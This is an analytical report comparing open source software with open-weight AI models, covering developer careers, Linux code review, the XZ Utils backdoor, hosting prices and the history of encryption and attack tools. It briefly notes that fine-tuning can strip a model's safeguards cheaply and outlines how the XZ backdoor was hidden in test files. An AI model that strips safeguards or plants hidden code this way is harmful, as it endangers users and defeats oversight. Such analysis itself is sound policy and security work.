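Lerner and Tirole proposed that programmers contribute to open source partly to show employers, investors and each other how good they are. They expected this motive to be stronger when these audiences can see the work, when effort makes a real difference to it, and when the result reveals a lot about the programmer's talent.

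Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024), in *Career Concerns As Public Good*, tested whether career concerns motivate open source work by studying about 22,900 GitHub users who moved to a new place, roughly a third of whom changed jobs at the same time. Before moving, the job changers were about 12 percent more active in open source than those who moved for other reasons. If developers change jobs every three years, such job hunting accounts for 4.9 percent of all open source activity. The extra work was more often in programming languages that pay well, and other users bookmarked and copied it less. Career concerns therefore do motivate contributions, but they explain only a small and less useful part of what people contribute.

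The evidence is mixed on whether contributing to open source helps a developer's career. In *Summary Analysis of the 2017 GitHub Open Source Survey*, 30 percent of respondents called open source very important to getting their current job, while 35 percent said it had mattered little or not at all. Hann and colleagues studied contributors to three Apache projects between 1998 and 2002 and found that making more contributions did not raise a programmer's pay. But programmers with a higher rank within the project, which other members award on merit, were paid 13 to 27 percent more. Employers seem to have valued the judgement of the project's members more than the volume of work.

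They were probably right to. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, measured the success of a contributor's work by how many other packages came to depend on it. Some people have repeated successes, but a lasting personal factor explains only about a fifth of that persistence. The rest fades over time, as if one success briefly helped the next. Even the lasting part may be fame or position and not talent. (They found no detectable change in this pattern after ChatGPT arrived.)

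Signalling mainly makes capable programmers easier to find. It can also draw in beginners, who may then learn something. *The Open Source Resume* (2025) describes a teaching programme through which thousands of students have made their first contributions. The aim is to help graduates in a job market where senior developers can use AI tools to do much of the work that employers used to give beginners.

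### Leaving with the code

When the people who run a project ignore its users, the users can take the code and start their own version, called a fork. The best-known case is the NCSA web server. Several of its developers left to start Netscape, and users found it harder to get a response to their suggestions. Behlendorf and six others began collecting fixes for the server themselves and released the result as Apache in 1995. By November 2000, Apache ran about 60 percent of the websites in a survey that covered nearly 24 million internet domains.

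Few forks end like that. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) found that developers rarely use forks on GitHub to continue failed projects, and that most such forks attract little interest. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) describes forks that compete with the original as rare and disruptive, with no guarantee that either version will succeed. The email program Sendmail split into several incompatible versions in the 1980s and early 1990s, and these largely disappeared only after the program's author completely rewrote it.

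The right to fork may still do some good when nobody uses it, because a maintainer who knows that users can leave has a reason to listen to them. Counting forks would not measure that effect. But the evidence for it is a few stories, of which the most favorable is Apache's.

### The gate that open source kept

An open source licence lets people change their own copies, but it doesn't oblige the project to accept their changes. In most projects, a few maintainers decide what goes into the official version. Apache's founders, for example, agreed from the start that many people could suggest changes and a smaller group could make them.

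Linux works this way on a much larger scale. Suppose an engineer at a small hosting company wants Linux to count how often a certain network card loses data. The engineer reads the driver, the part of Linux that operates the card, and adds a counter. The company can use the new version that afternoon without asking anyone's permission. But the company would have to add the counter again to each new release, so the engineer would like the Linux project to adopt it.

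Linux developers do most of this by email. The engineer sends the change to the maintainers of that driver and to a public mailing list, with an explanation and a line certifying the right to contribute it. One reviewer replies that Linux already has a standard way to report such counts and that the driver should use it. The engineer rewrites the change. A second reviewer notices that two processors could update the counter at the same moment and lose a count, so the engineer sends a third version.

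A maintainer responsible for networking then accepts it into a separate copy of the code, where developers test it alongside other pending work. When Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, next opens a two-week period for new features, the maintainers send him what they have collected. After seven or eight more weeks of testing, the counter is part of Linux. According to Lerner and Tirole, Torvalds early on began to write less code and assess more of other people's, and by 2002 a group of lieutenants made most decisions while he kept the final say. Many other projects use GitHub, where the contributor edits a personal copy of the code and sends a "pull request" asking the maintainers to merge the changes.

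The engineer in this example has learned two things about writing drivers from people who read the change carefully because they had to decide whether to accept it. *From a Firm-Based to a Community-Based Model of Knowledge Creation*, a case study of Linux, describes its development as learning through criticism and the correction of errors. Reviewing changes before accepting them is part of how that learning happens.

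A small share of contributors write most of the code accepted into open source projects. Lerner and Tirole cite an analysis of 25 million lines of open source code in which three-quarters of the nearly 13,000 contributors had contributed only once and the top tenth had written 72 percent of the code. At Apache, 15 developers made between 83 and 91 percent of the changes, although a much wider group reported problems. By the end of 2021, one programmer, Sindre Sorhus, was maintaining more than 1,000 projects and had reviewed tens of thousands of proposed changes.

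The Harvard estimate is even more lopsided, with about 5 percent of developers producing about 96 percent of the value. But it weights each package by the number of firms that use it, so a programmer who worked on one very popular package ranks far above an equally good one who worked on something obscure.

It would be a mistake to conclude that open source could have admitted the 5 percent and shut out everyone else. Torvalds was a 21-year-old student when he started Linux, and Behlendorf was the same age when he started on Apache. Somebody choosing in advance who deserved to see the code of Unix or the NCSA server could easily have left them out. (For every such success there were many 21-year-olds whose projects went nowhere, but letting them try cost very little.)

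### The XZ Utils backdoor

By the end of 2022, an attacker could approve changes to XZ Utils, a set of tools for compressing files. Nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of Linux, used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Its lead maintainer was Lasse Collin, who had worked on it since 2005.

In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, legitimate improvements, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). In April 2022 another user, "Jigar Kumar", began complaining about slow releases and pressuring Collin. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), Jia Tan was able to merge a change alone by December and had probably become a co-maintainer.

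In early 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. The malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data, so a reviewer who read only the main source code would have missed it. Altered build scripts extracted the code and inserted it into the finished program. On a vulnerable machine, it interfered with the program that handles remote logins, letting the attacker run commands without logging in.

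XZ Utils 5.6.0, which contained the backdoor, came out on 24 February. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) reports that Debian went back to an older version on 28 March. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, had noticed that remote logins were unusually slow and traced the delay to XZ Utils. He could do that partly because the code was open to inspection, but a more careful attacker might not have slowed the logins.

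Jia Tan, the attacker, was free to copy and change XZ Utils from the first day, but this was nearly useless for the attack because hardly anyone would have installed a stranger's altered copy. The attacker needed to change the official release, which Debian and Fedora would pass on to their users, so he spent about a year earning enough trust to merge changes into it. Review protected XZ Utils until Jia Tan could approve his own changes.

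*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that several people approve each change, along with automatic checks on what the finished software does. This would help, but a project that depends on one tired volunteer may not have enough people to approve changes this way. Being suspicious of contributors also has drawbacks. Jia Tan's broad involvement looks odd in hindsight, but *Wolves in the Repository* points out that an enthusiastic newcomer can behave in much the same way. A project that turned away everyone like that would lose some of its best future maintainers.

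### Which permissions the gains depended on

The best evidence suggests that developers became more capable because they were allowed to change the code and a project reviewed their changes. In Nagle's study, companies that contributed did better than companies that didn't, though both had the same software at the same price. This is one study of large companies, its estimates range from 11 to 100 percent, and some of the difference probably reflects which companies chose to contribute. Research on startups also suggests that contributing helps, whether through knowledge, attention or influence.

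None of these studies isolates the effect of permission to read the code, which comes with all of this because nobody can sensibly change code they can't read. They don't isolate the effect of permission to distribute it either. Without that permission there would be no shared Linux to contribute to, although its most dramatic use, the fork, is too rare to account directly for much of the gain. The studies also don't test how much users benefited from having no supplier who could cut them off.

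The effect of openness is hard to separate from the effect of price, because most users of open source never submit code. They save money and perhaps trouble, but they might have done nearly as well with a free closed program. A good test would compare firms that use open source with firms that use free but closed software of similar quality, and none of these studies does this. So the second premise has decent support for the minority who contribute and little for everyone else.

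Even contributors' learning depended on maintainers who could refuse a change and explain why. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model also has permission to change it, but fine-tuning produces a new set of numbers that no maintainer can review line by line.

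## Comparing open-weight models with open source software

A maintainer can't review weights line by line because nobody wrote them. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the ones and zeros that a computer runs. AI developers also write code, but they produce the weights by using that code to train a model on an enormous collection of text, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months.

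Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, argue that weights released without the training data lack much of what made source code useful. They give the example of Apple, which built Darwin, the core of its Mac and iPhone operating systems, on other people's open source software. Apple could do this because it had the source code, not just the compiled programs. On this view, an open-weight model is closer to freeware, which costs nothing but comes without source code, than to Linux.

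### A model without its training data

The Open Source Definition, the software industry's usual standard, requires source code in the form programmers would prefer for making changes. Nobel and colleagues say that weights alone don't meet it. An outsider can fine-tune a model with its weights, but also needs the original data to train a larger version or change the architecture (the structure of the calculations that use the weights). They write that no engineer outside Meta could have used the weights of its Llama 2 model to build the next best one.

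Nobody can recover the training data from the weights either. Training compresses the data and loses most of the detail, so Nobel and colleagues compare the task to working out a recipe from the finished cake. If a model uses the word "delve" too often, outsiders can guess that this came from formal Nigerian English in the training text, but they can't check. By contrast, someone who finds a fault in Linux can often trace it to a particular line of code.

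The comparison with a compiled program fits rebuilding a model much better than modifying one. Altering a compiled program is slow, specialised work, while fine-tuning a model takes some examples of the desired behaviour and a modest amount of computing. Nobel and colleagues themselves note that an attacker can remove a model's safeguards for less than $200. Even a developer who has all the training data will usually correct unwanted behaviour by training the existing weights a little more, since starting again would be wasteful. The data also wouldn't make a model readable as source code does a program, because it doesn't show which parts of it produced a given answer.

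### Using and inspecting a model

Free use carries over fairly well, depending on the licence. The Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone use its R1 model commercially, modify it and train other models on its outputs. Meta's licence for Llama bans certain uses and requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so Meta can still refuse its largest competitors.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle to running open-weight models than it was to running open source software. Linux runs on an ordinary PC. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) studies open-weight models with between 0.6 billion and 480 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the smallest needs 0.6 gigabytes of memory, which a phone has, and the largest needs 480 gigabytes, many times what a laptop has. Most people who want to use a large model therefore rent it from a hosting company.

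In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma divide an AI system into eight components, including computing, data, weights and the people who build it. A developer can open some of them and keep others closed. They argue that open weights alone can give an illusion of competition, because a startup with a free model may still depend on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for machines and on Nvidia for chips, which work best with Nvidia's own programming tools. Electricity is also scarce, and in some regions new data centres wait five to seven years for a grid connection. But these shortages are a much bigger problem for a company trying to train a frontier model than for one trying to rent enough capacity to run one.

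The ability to inspect open source software carries over only partly to open-weight models. With the weights, researchers studying how a model behaves can run it on any input as often as they like, examine the calculations inside it and publish what they find. With a closed model, they can usually only send questions and read the answers, and the developer may change the model before anyone repeats the test.

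Open weights are less valuable to engineers who want to learn how to build a model. They would probably learn more from a technical paper on how a company trained its model. A company can publish such a paper without releasing the weights, or the reverse.

### Combining two people's changes

The chipmakers Intel and AMD each maintain the parts of Linux that support their own chips. They send their work to the main project, and everyone who installs Linux gets both companies' changes. Nobel and colleagues say nothing like this is possible with open weights, because a contributor can't predict how a change will affect the rest of the model.

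For example, suppose a very small model multiplies its input by two weights, both set to 1, but it should double the input. One team fixes it by changing the first weight to 2. Another team, working separately, changes the second weight to 2. Each team now has a correct model, but applying both changes produces a model that multiplies by 4.

A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. Each can affect many kinds of answer, and fine-tuning may change all of them slightly. A reviewer can't tell from the weights whether a change that improves the model's medical answers has made its legal answers worse. The only way to find out is to test the new model, and no test covers everything.

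People sometimes average the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same original, and the result can be better than either. They find out whether it worked by testing it. A technique called LoRA is closer to a software patch. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, which people can share as a separate file. But the file works only with the model it was trained for, so when the developer releases a new version, everyone has to train their additions again. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own records cannot leave that work to the developer, the way an engineer can leave maintenance to the Linux project once it accepts a change.

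Users' improvements can still reach the developer indirectly. Users publish training examples, report failures and show which uses are popular, and the developer can use all of this for its next model. Jamison and Yu tried to measure the effect with data from Hugging Face. They found that having 100 more developers build on a model was associated with a gain of 0.05 in its successor's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the average model scored about 0.25.

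That would be a large effect, but the estimate comes from only 62 pairs of successive models and is significant only at the 10 percent level, a lenient standard. Popular models may also have better-funded successors, although the study controls for model size and for lasting differences between companies. Even if the effect is real, the developer decides what to use and whether to release the result, whereas Linux contributors get the improved version automatically.

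### Building on someone else's model

Nobel and colleagues go too far when they say that open weights don't allow true forks because fine-tuning can't take a model beyond its original architecture and training data. In their 2026 article, they themselves cite an experiment called s1, in which researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning from Google's closed model Gemini. Qwen's score on a hard mathematics competition roughly doubled, even though the researchers didn't have its original training data.

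The experiment also used distillation, which can spread an advance from one model to another without merging their weights. The researchers needed the weights of the model they were training, but not those of the model it learned from. Some of the benefit that people credit to open weights therefore comes from access to a good model's outputs, which a closed service also provides unless its terms forbid using them for training.

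Some developers release everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes its OLMo models with their training data and code, and the research group EleutherAI trained GPT-Neo on a public dataset called the Pile. Anyone with enough chips can rebuild these models and change them at any stage. Withholding training data is therefore the developer's choice. However, according to Nobel and colleagues, models trained on public data rarely match those trained on carefully selected private collections.

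Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars (Nagle and Yue, 2025, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*), whereas Linus Torvalds could start Linux as a student. If Alibaba stopped releasing Qwen, its users could keep fine-tuning the last version for years, but they probably couldn't pay to train the next one.

All the heavily used models in Nagle and Yue's data came from companies. The *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) from OpenUK, a group that promotes open technology, also describes models as mostly corporate, but describes many of the tools around them as the work of individuals and communities on GitHub. Those tools are ordinary open source software, so the history of Linux is a good guide to them.

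Companies fund both open source software and open-weight models. Nobel and colleagues contrast AI companies with the volunteers who built open source software, but they also cite a 2020 survey in which nearly half of open source contributors were paid by their employers. The difference is that Qwen depends on Alibaba, whereas many companies pay for Linux, and if one of them left, the others could carry on with the same code.

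Still, plenty of people build on open weights. In Jamison and Yu's data, the median model had eight developers building on it in a given month, and the most popular had 534. Most of this work adapts a model for a particular purpose and does not compete with the original, so it is more like writing programs for Linux than building a rival to it.

### Leaving a supplier

Of the benefits of open source software, the one open-weight models best preserve is customers' freedom to change suppliers. In 2025, 16 hosting companies offered DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, while GPT-5 was available there only from OpenAI and Microsoft. Customers who dislike their host's prices can move to another host and keep the same model, whereas leaving a closed model means rewriting their instructions for a different one and testing everything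 again.

A downloaded copy is also safe from a shutdown like that of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It stays the same until the owner changes it, which matters to a hospital or a bank that has spent months checking how a model behaves.

A downloaded copy of an open-weight model doesn't improve by itself. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If developers stopped releasing new open models, the gap would be about 16 months after a year of progress in closed ones. The owner of a copy can leave a hosting provider at any time but still needs some company to keep publishing better weights.

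### Why companies release weights

Jamison and Yu examined why companies give away models that are expensive to train. They studied 95 open models released by Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025, and scored each for openness on six criteria, including its licence and how much its developer disclosed about the data. They concluded that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They argue that companies release weights mainly for later gains, because more developers build on the model, the company learns from them, and its next model is better and attracts more developers.

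This is plausible, but the method partly assumes it. Jamison and Yu couldn't observe what openness costs a company, so they chose cost figures that fitted the companies' decisions and then divided the return between the present and the future. Any other motive for openness would probably show up as an expected future gain. Nobel and colleagues suggest one for Meta, which could use a free model to weaken rivals such as OpenAI that charge for access.

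Jamison and Yu also found that openness attracts fewer extra developers as models get stronger. Their estimates imply that a rise of 0.1 on the openness scale, which runs from 0 to 1, goes with about 48 percent more adoption for a model of median quality but about 19 percent less for the strongest model in the data. Jamison and Yu suggest this is because strong models need so much hardware that most developers have to rent them anyway, though they didn't test this explanation.

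If the pattern holds, the companies with the best models have the least to gain from releasing them. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 doesn't fit the pattern well, since the company said K3 rivalled the best closed models. One release doesn't settle whether the pattern holds, but the supply of strong open models depends on a few companies continuing to find it worthwhile to release them.

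### Who uses open models

Nagle and Yue collected OpenRouter's daily prices and usage figures from May to September 2025. They measured usage in tokens, the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, so he may have an interest in the result.

Closed models processed about 80 percent of the tokens and earned about 96 percent of the revenue. Open models cost about a sixth as much per token on average, yet scored about 90 percent as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The average time for an open model to match the best closed model on that test fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

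Nagle and Yue attribute the low prices largely to competition between hosts. But having several hosts does not guarantee that they compete on price. Five services, including Amazon's and Google's, offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and all charged the same price, presumably because Anthropic set it.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results, using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service. (Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft and one at Amazon, and both companies sell access to open and closed models.) The paper found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, but consistently had less than 30 percent of the usage. Open models' share grew until August 2025 and then fell. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 during the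 year, mostly to serve open models.

Usage seems to have shifted a great deal in 2026. By August, open models were processing most of the text at Vercel, but about two-thirds of the spending there went to Anthropic, with the rest split among all other developers, open and closed. Vercel's customers differ from OpenRouter's, so the two sets of figures don't form a single trend, but in both, open models account for a much larger share of usage than of spending.

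### The $24.8 billion in unrealised savings

Nagle and Yue's best-known figure is an estimate of how much customers could have saved in 2025 by choosing open models more often. For each week of the summer, they identified closed models that had a cheaper open alternative with a higher score on a standard test, then calculated what customers would have saved by switching.

For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and programming, and it cost $0.18 per million input tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. A company processing a billion input tokens would have paid $180 with Qwen instead of $2,000 with GPT-4.1. If no open model was both better and cheaper, the calculation assumed that the customer kept its existing model.

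Nagle and Yue repeated this with four tests and three ways of choosing the replacement. The median saving was 70.6 percent of everything that OpenRouter's customers spent. They then applied that percentage to the whole market for models that businesses build into their own software, which they put at $35.1 billion for 2025:

0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion

With other assumptions, the estimate ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion, which matches the range that the Linux Foundation has publicised.

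OpenRouter handled only about half a percent of that market, so the estimate depends heavily on whether its customers are typical. Nagle and Yue think they probably favor open models more than most customers do, which would make the estimate too low. The size of the market is also uncertain. The $35.1 billion figure is based on an estimate of $8.6 billion for the first half of the year and assumes that spending roughly tripled in the second half. If spending had stayed level, the same method would give about $12 billion.

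The calculation also assumes that test scores and prices capture everything customers care about. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and list reasons a customer might sensibly stay with a closed model, including reliability, legal accountability and the cost of switching. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet models mainly took business from older versions and had little effect on other companies' models. This suggests that customers valued something in Sonnet that the tests didn't measure, or at least disliked switching. Price per token can also mislead, because some models use many more tokens than others to reach the same answer.

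Other customers may be misinformed. Nagle and Yue met people who believed that using an open model would expose their company's data to competitors, and others who thought that foreign operatives could intercept a company's questions to a foreign model running on the company's own machines. Better information would help these customers. But if a company has tested Qwen and found it unreliable for its purposes, the saving was not available to it.

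Even if the whole $24.8 billion were available, most of it would be a transfer from closed developers to their customers, so the economy as a whole would gain less. Closed developers also use some of that revenue to train stronger models, which open developers then distill. If everybody switched to open models, open developers might have less to copy.

### Open models and economic growth

In 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, prepared *Benefits of AI openness* for the G7 governments. The OECD paper reports a positive and statistically significant relationship between open source AI activity and economic growth across 33 countries, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*.

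The OECD measured that activity by contributions on GitHub, so its result has the same weakness as the European Commission's study of open source software. GitHub contributions are also a poor measure of open-weight releases. If OpenUK is right that companies share models mainly on Hugging Face while communities build tools on GitHub, the OECD's result is mostly about tools. A country could contribute a lot to AI software without releasing any competitive models.

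The OECD also reports that open models achieve about 90 percent of closed models' performance at launch. This agrees with Nagle and Yue's figure, but the two may not be independent because the OECD drew partly on outside research. The paper leaves risks for later work.

Open weights clearly help in some cases. Nobel and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 did about as well as leading closed models at suggesting diagnoses for difficult cases from a Boston teaching hospital. A hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company. Goldman Sachs, AT&T and DoorDash have used Llama for work such as customer service and document review. But we can't tell from these examples how much worse a closed model would have been, and nobody seems to have studied open weights the way Nagle studied firms that use open source software.

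### What a cheap closed service would also give

If a developer kept its weights private but charged as little as the hosts of open models do, its customers would get only some of the benefits of an open-weight model.

| Benefit | Open source software | Open-weight model | Cheap closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | Free, apart from running costs | Close to the cost of computing | Only while the developer keeps it low |
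| Adapting it | Any change | Any fine-tuning, but rarely a full rebuild | Whatever fine-tuning the developer allows |
| Keeping data in-house | Yes | Yes, with enough hardware | Usually not |
| Protection from being cut off | Yes | Yes, for versions already released | No |
| Outside inspection | Reading the code | Experiments on the weights | Mostly questions and answers |
| Combining users' improvements | Routine | Difficult | Up to the developer |

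Nagle and Yue also estimated what users of open models would have paid in 2025 if those models had not existed and they had moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Across the whole market, the extra cost came to between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year, or roughly 25 to 85 percent more than these users were paying. That is far less than the sixfold difference in average prices. Many of them could have used small, cheap closed models such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. Nagle and Yue add that customers could also get some of the $24.8 billion in savings by switching from expensive closed models to cheaper closed ones.

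This calculation probably understates how much open models lower prices, because it takes closed models' prices as given, and closed developers might charge more without open competitors. Nagle and Yue think so, but they can't tell from their data how much more. A closed developer's discount is also less secure, because the developer can end it at any time. Any company with the hardware can keep selling access to an open model, even if the model's developer would prefer it to stop.

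The calculation also leaves out the gains in most of the other rows of the table. These may be worth almost nothing to a startup that summarises customer reviews, since a cheap closed service would do nearly as well. But they may be worth a lot to a hospital that can't send its records elsewhere, or to a researcher who needs to experiment on the weights. A closed developer can meet some of these needs with private contracts and special access, but then it again decides who gets access. No study has added up what such users gain.

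The third premise, that open-weight models have the same mechanisms as open source software, is therefore only partly true. Free use and the ability to leave a supplier carry over well. But the best evidence on software is about companies that contributed to a shared project and learned from its reviewers, and open weights offer very little opportunity for either. We therefore can't use Nagle's estimates for Linux to predict what a company gains by downloading Kimi. The direct evidence so far is of a saving on the order of $1 billion a year. The benefits to privacy, research and independence may be larger, but nobody has measured them.

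## What happened when dangerous software was openly available

The fourth premise concerns misuse, and open source software has long been misused. Programmers have given away strong encryption since 1991 and tools for finding weaknesses in other people's computers since at least 1995. Officials and security experts predicted serious harm from both, and criminals did use them. This history supports the premise if the harm was small and whatever kept it small also applies to AI models.

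### The fight over encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It soon spread abroad over the internet. US law treated encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

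The government's first worry was that encryption would hinder its own intelligence gathering. The federal appeals court opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (9th Cir. 1999) quotes a State Department official who warned that the spread of encryption would help foreign targets hide information from American intelligence.

Police worried that encryption would defeat wiretaps. Freeh (1997), in *Encryption Statement of Louis J. Freeh, Director Federal Bureau of Investigation*, told senators that encryption without police access "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". He wanted users to leave a copy of their keys with a trusted company, which would hand them over under a court order. His evidence was weak. Encryption had frustrated 12 of the FBI's court-approved intercepts in 1996, up from 5 the year before. He also mentioned a plot to blow up 11 airliners, but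 police had found the encrypted files in that case on a laptop seized during an arrest, rather than through a wiretap.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented. The State Department told him he needed a licence for the paper, the source code and even the instructions in English, though it later dropped its claim to the paper. He sued in 1995. The export rules let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review their final decision. The rules also exempted source code printed on paper but covered the same code on a floppy disk, so supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its code as a book, shipped the book to Europe and scanned it.

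In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein, holding that the licensing scheme violated the right to free speech. The ruling didn't last, though people often remember the case as ending the controls. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, and lost in 2003 because the judge found he had no standing to sue.

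The Bureau of Export Administration's new rules, *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), were less strict for open source code than for most commercial products. A company selling encryption software usually had to submit it for a technical review first, while someone publishing open source encryption code only had to email the government its web address. Knowingly sending the code to countries such as Iran and North Korea remained illegal, but posting it where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly sending it there.

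### What followed for commerce and the police

The controls had weakened everybody's security. Netscape offered a strong version of its web browser to Americans and a weak one to the rest of the world. The weak version used 40-bit keys. There are 2⁴⁰ of these, or about 1.1 trillion, few enough for a computer to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the number, so the 128-bit keys in the strong version would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long to search. The strong version was so much trouble to get that many Americans used the weak one too. Some websites still supported the old export-grade encryption in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

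A study released by NIST, the US standards agency, estimates that the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a public method that anyone may use, produced $250 billion in economic benefits over 20 years. *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Schneier, 2019) quotes a much smaller figure from the same study, $8.9 billion for the 169 organisations that answered its survey. Most of the $250 billion is therefore extrapolated, and the estimate covers the benefits of AES alone, not those of ending export controls. Still, online banking and shopping could hardly have grown as they did if criminals had been able to break the encryption.

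Openly available encryption software caused the police few problems at first. Webster (2000), in *Crypto must be controlled*, reported that FBI director Louis Freeh had told senators that year that the bureau lost 53 cases to encryption in 1999. But *Going Dark?* (2016), from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, found that only 147 of the 32,539 wiretaps US courts reported from 2001 to 2014 involved encryption. Police failed to read 15 of those, the first in 2012. The paper concluded that encryption was an insignificant obstacle to most investigations.

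Later figures weaken that conclusion. In 2015 police encountered encryption in 13 wiretaps and could not read 11 of them, according to Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016). By 2020 the number they could not read had risen to 383, according to the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* puts it at 486, or 28 percent of the 1,735 wiretaps that judges authorised that year. The share is closer to 35 percent without the 329 wiretaps for which prosecutors submitted no data.

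So Freeh was partly right, but about 20 years early. PGP was always awkward to use, and few criminals bothered with it. The numbers rose after Apple, WhatsApp and others built encryption into ordinary phones and messaging apps and turned it on by default. Freeh had foreseen this, admitting that no policy would keep strong encryption from every criminal and worrying more about a national communications system that the police couldn't read. A dangerous tool can therefore be freely available for decades and do little harm until someone makes it convenient, so a lack of harm in the first few years is weak evidence that it's safe.

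The losses to police are harder to measure. An FBI official, Amy Hess, objected that the wiretap counts were too low because agents who expected encryption didn't pursue a wiretap at all, according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015). She may have been right, since judges authorised 58 percent fewer wiretaps in 2025 than in 2015, though agencies give other reasons for some of the fall. But wiretaps still led to 5,633 arrests in 2025, slightly more than the year before, and violent crime in the United States has roughly halved since the early 1990s. Police also gained other sources, such as location records and the contents of seized phones. "Devastate" was too strong, but nobody has counted the crimes that went unsolved because of encryption, and the intelligence agencies' losses are secret.

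### Publishing tools for attack

In April 1995 two security researchers, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, released SATAN, a free program that scanned a network for known weaknesses. The wave of break-ins that critics expected never came, but defenders were slow to use the program. In late 1996 Farmer surveyed about 1,700 prominent websites, including those of banks and newspapers, and found serious weaknesses in more than 60 percent.

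In 2003, the programmer H. D. Moore released Metasploit, an open source collection of working attack code. It exploits weaknesses, whereas SATAN only found them. The user picks a known flaw, enters the address of a target and chooses what to do after breaking in, such as opening a remote connection. Before Metasploit, people had to find or write separate code for each flaw.

With a public attack tool, a company's security team can attack its own server to see whether a fix worked. A successful test attack persuades managers who would ignore a written warning. Publishing attack tools also puts pressure on software makers to fix flaws. Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, told Microsoft in 2011 that intruders could extract passwords from the memory of a Windows computer. Microsoft saw no serious problem, so Delpy released Mimikatz, a free tool that extracts them. Microsoft later added protections.

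Criminals use the same tools. In 2016 the security company Kaspersky described a gang that moved through Russian banks' networks with Metasploit's remote-control component and then scheduled transfers of $200 a minute. Criminals also use closed tools. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for simulating attacks, is sold only to vetted customers, but criminals run pirated copies. In 2023 Microsoft linked those copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on health care organisations, in which attackers encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key. Vetting buyers may have stopped some amateurs from getting the tool, but it did not stop serious criminals.

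### Whether disclosure brings attacks

Researchers usually can't know whether a particular intruder would have succeeded without Metasploit. They have had more success measuring what happens after someone publishes a software flaw.

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used 14 honeypots, computers that exist only to record attacks. They counted attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen software flaws during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. They then compared the change in attacks on published flaws with the change for flaws that were still secret.

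Publishing a flaw without a patch (the software maker's fix) added an average of 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public cut attacks by 0.48 a day.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but the numbers are fragile. The 0.74 is an average of eight comparisons, and all of it comes from the first three, which end in January 2003; publication made almost no difference in the other five. In a regression that followed each flaw over time, publication added only about 0.11 attacks a day, and a patch was associated with a further rise. Once the regression accounted for the time since the patch's release, the patch again reduced attacks. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few heavily attacked flaws could easily change the result.

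Patches also help attackers. When a flaw was published with a patch, the first attack came 16 days later on average, compared with 40 days when it was published without one. An attacker can compare the program before and after the repair to find the flaw. Honeypots record attempted attacks, and those attempts fail on patched computers, so the finding doesn't mean that patches do more harm than good. But people who install patches late are exposed to attackers who have just learned about the flaw from the patch.

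Attackers have probably become faster since then. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* reports that honeypots recorded attacks on one flaw within six days of exploit code being published.

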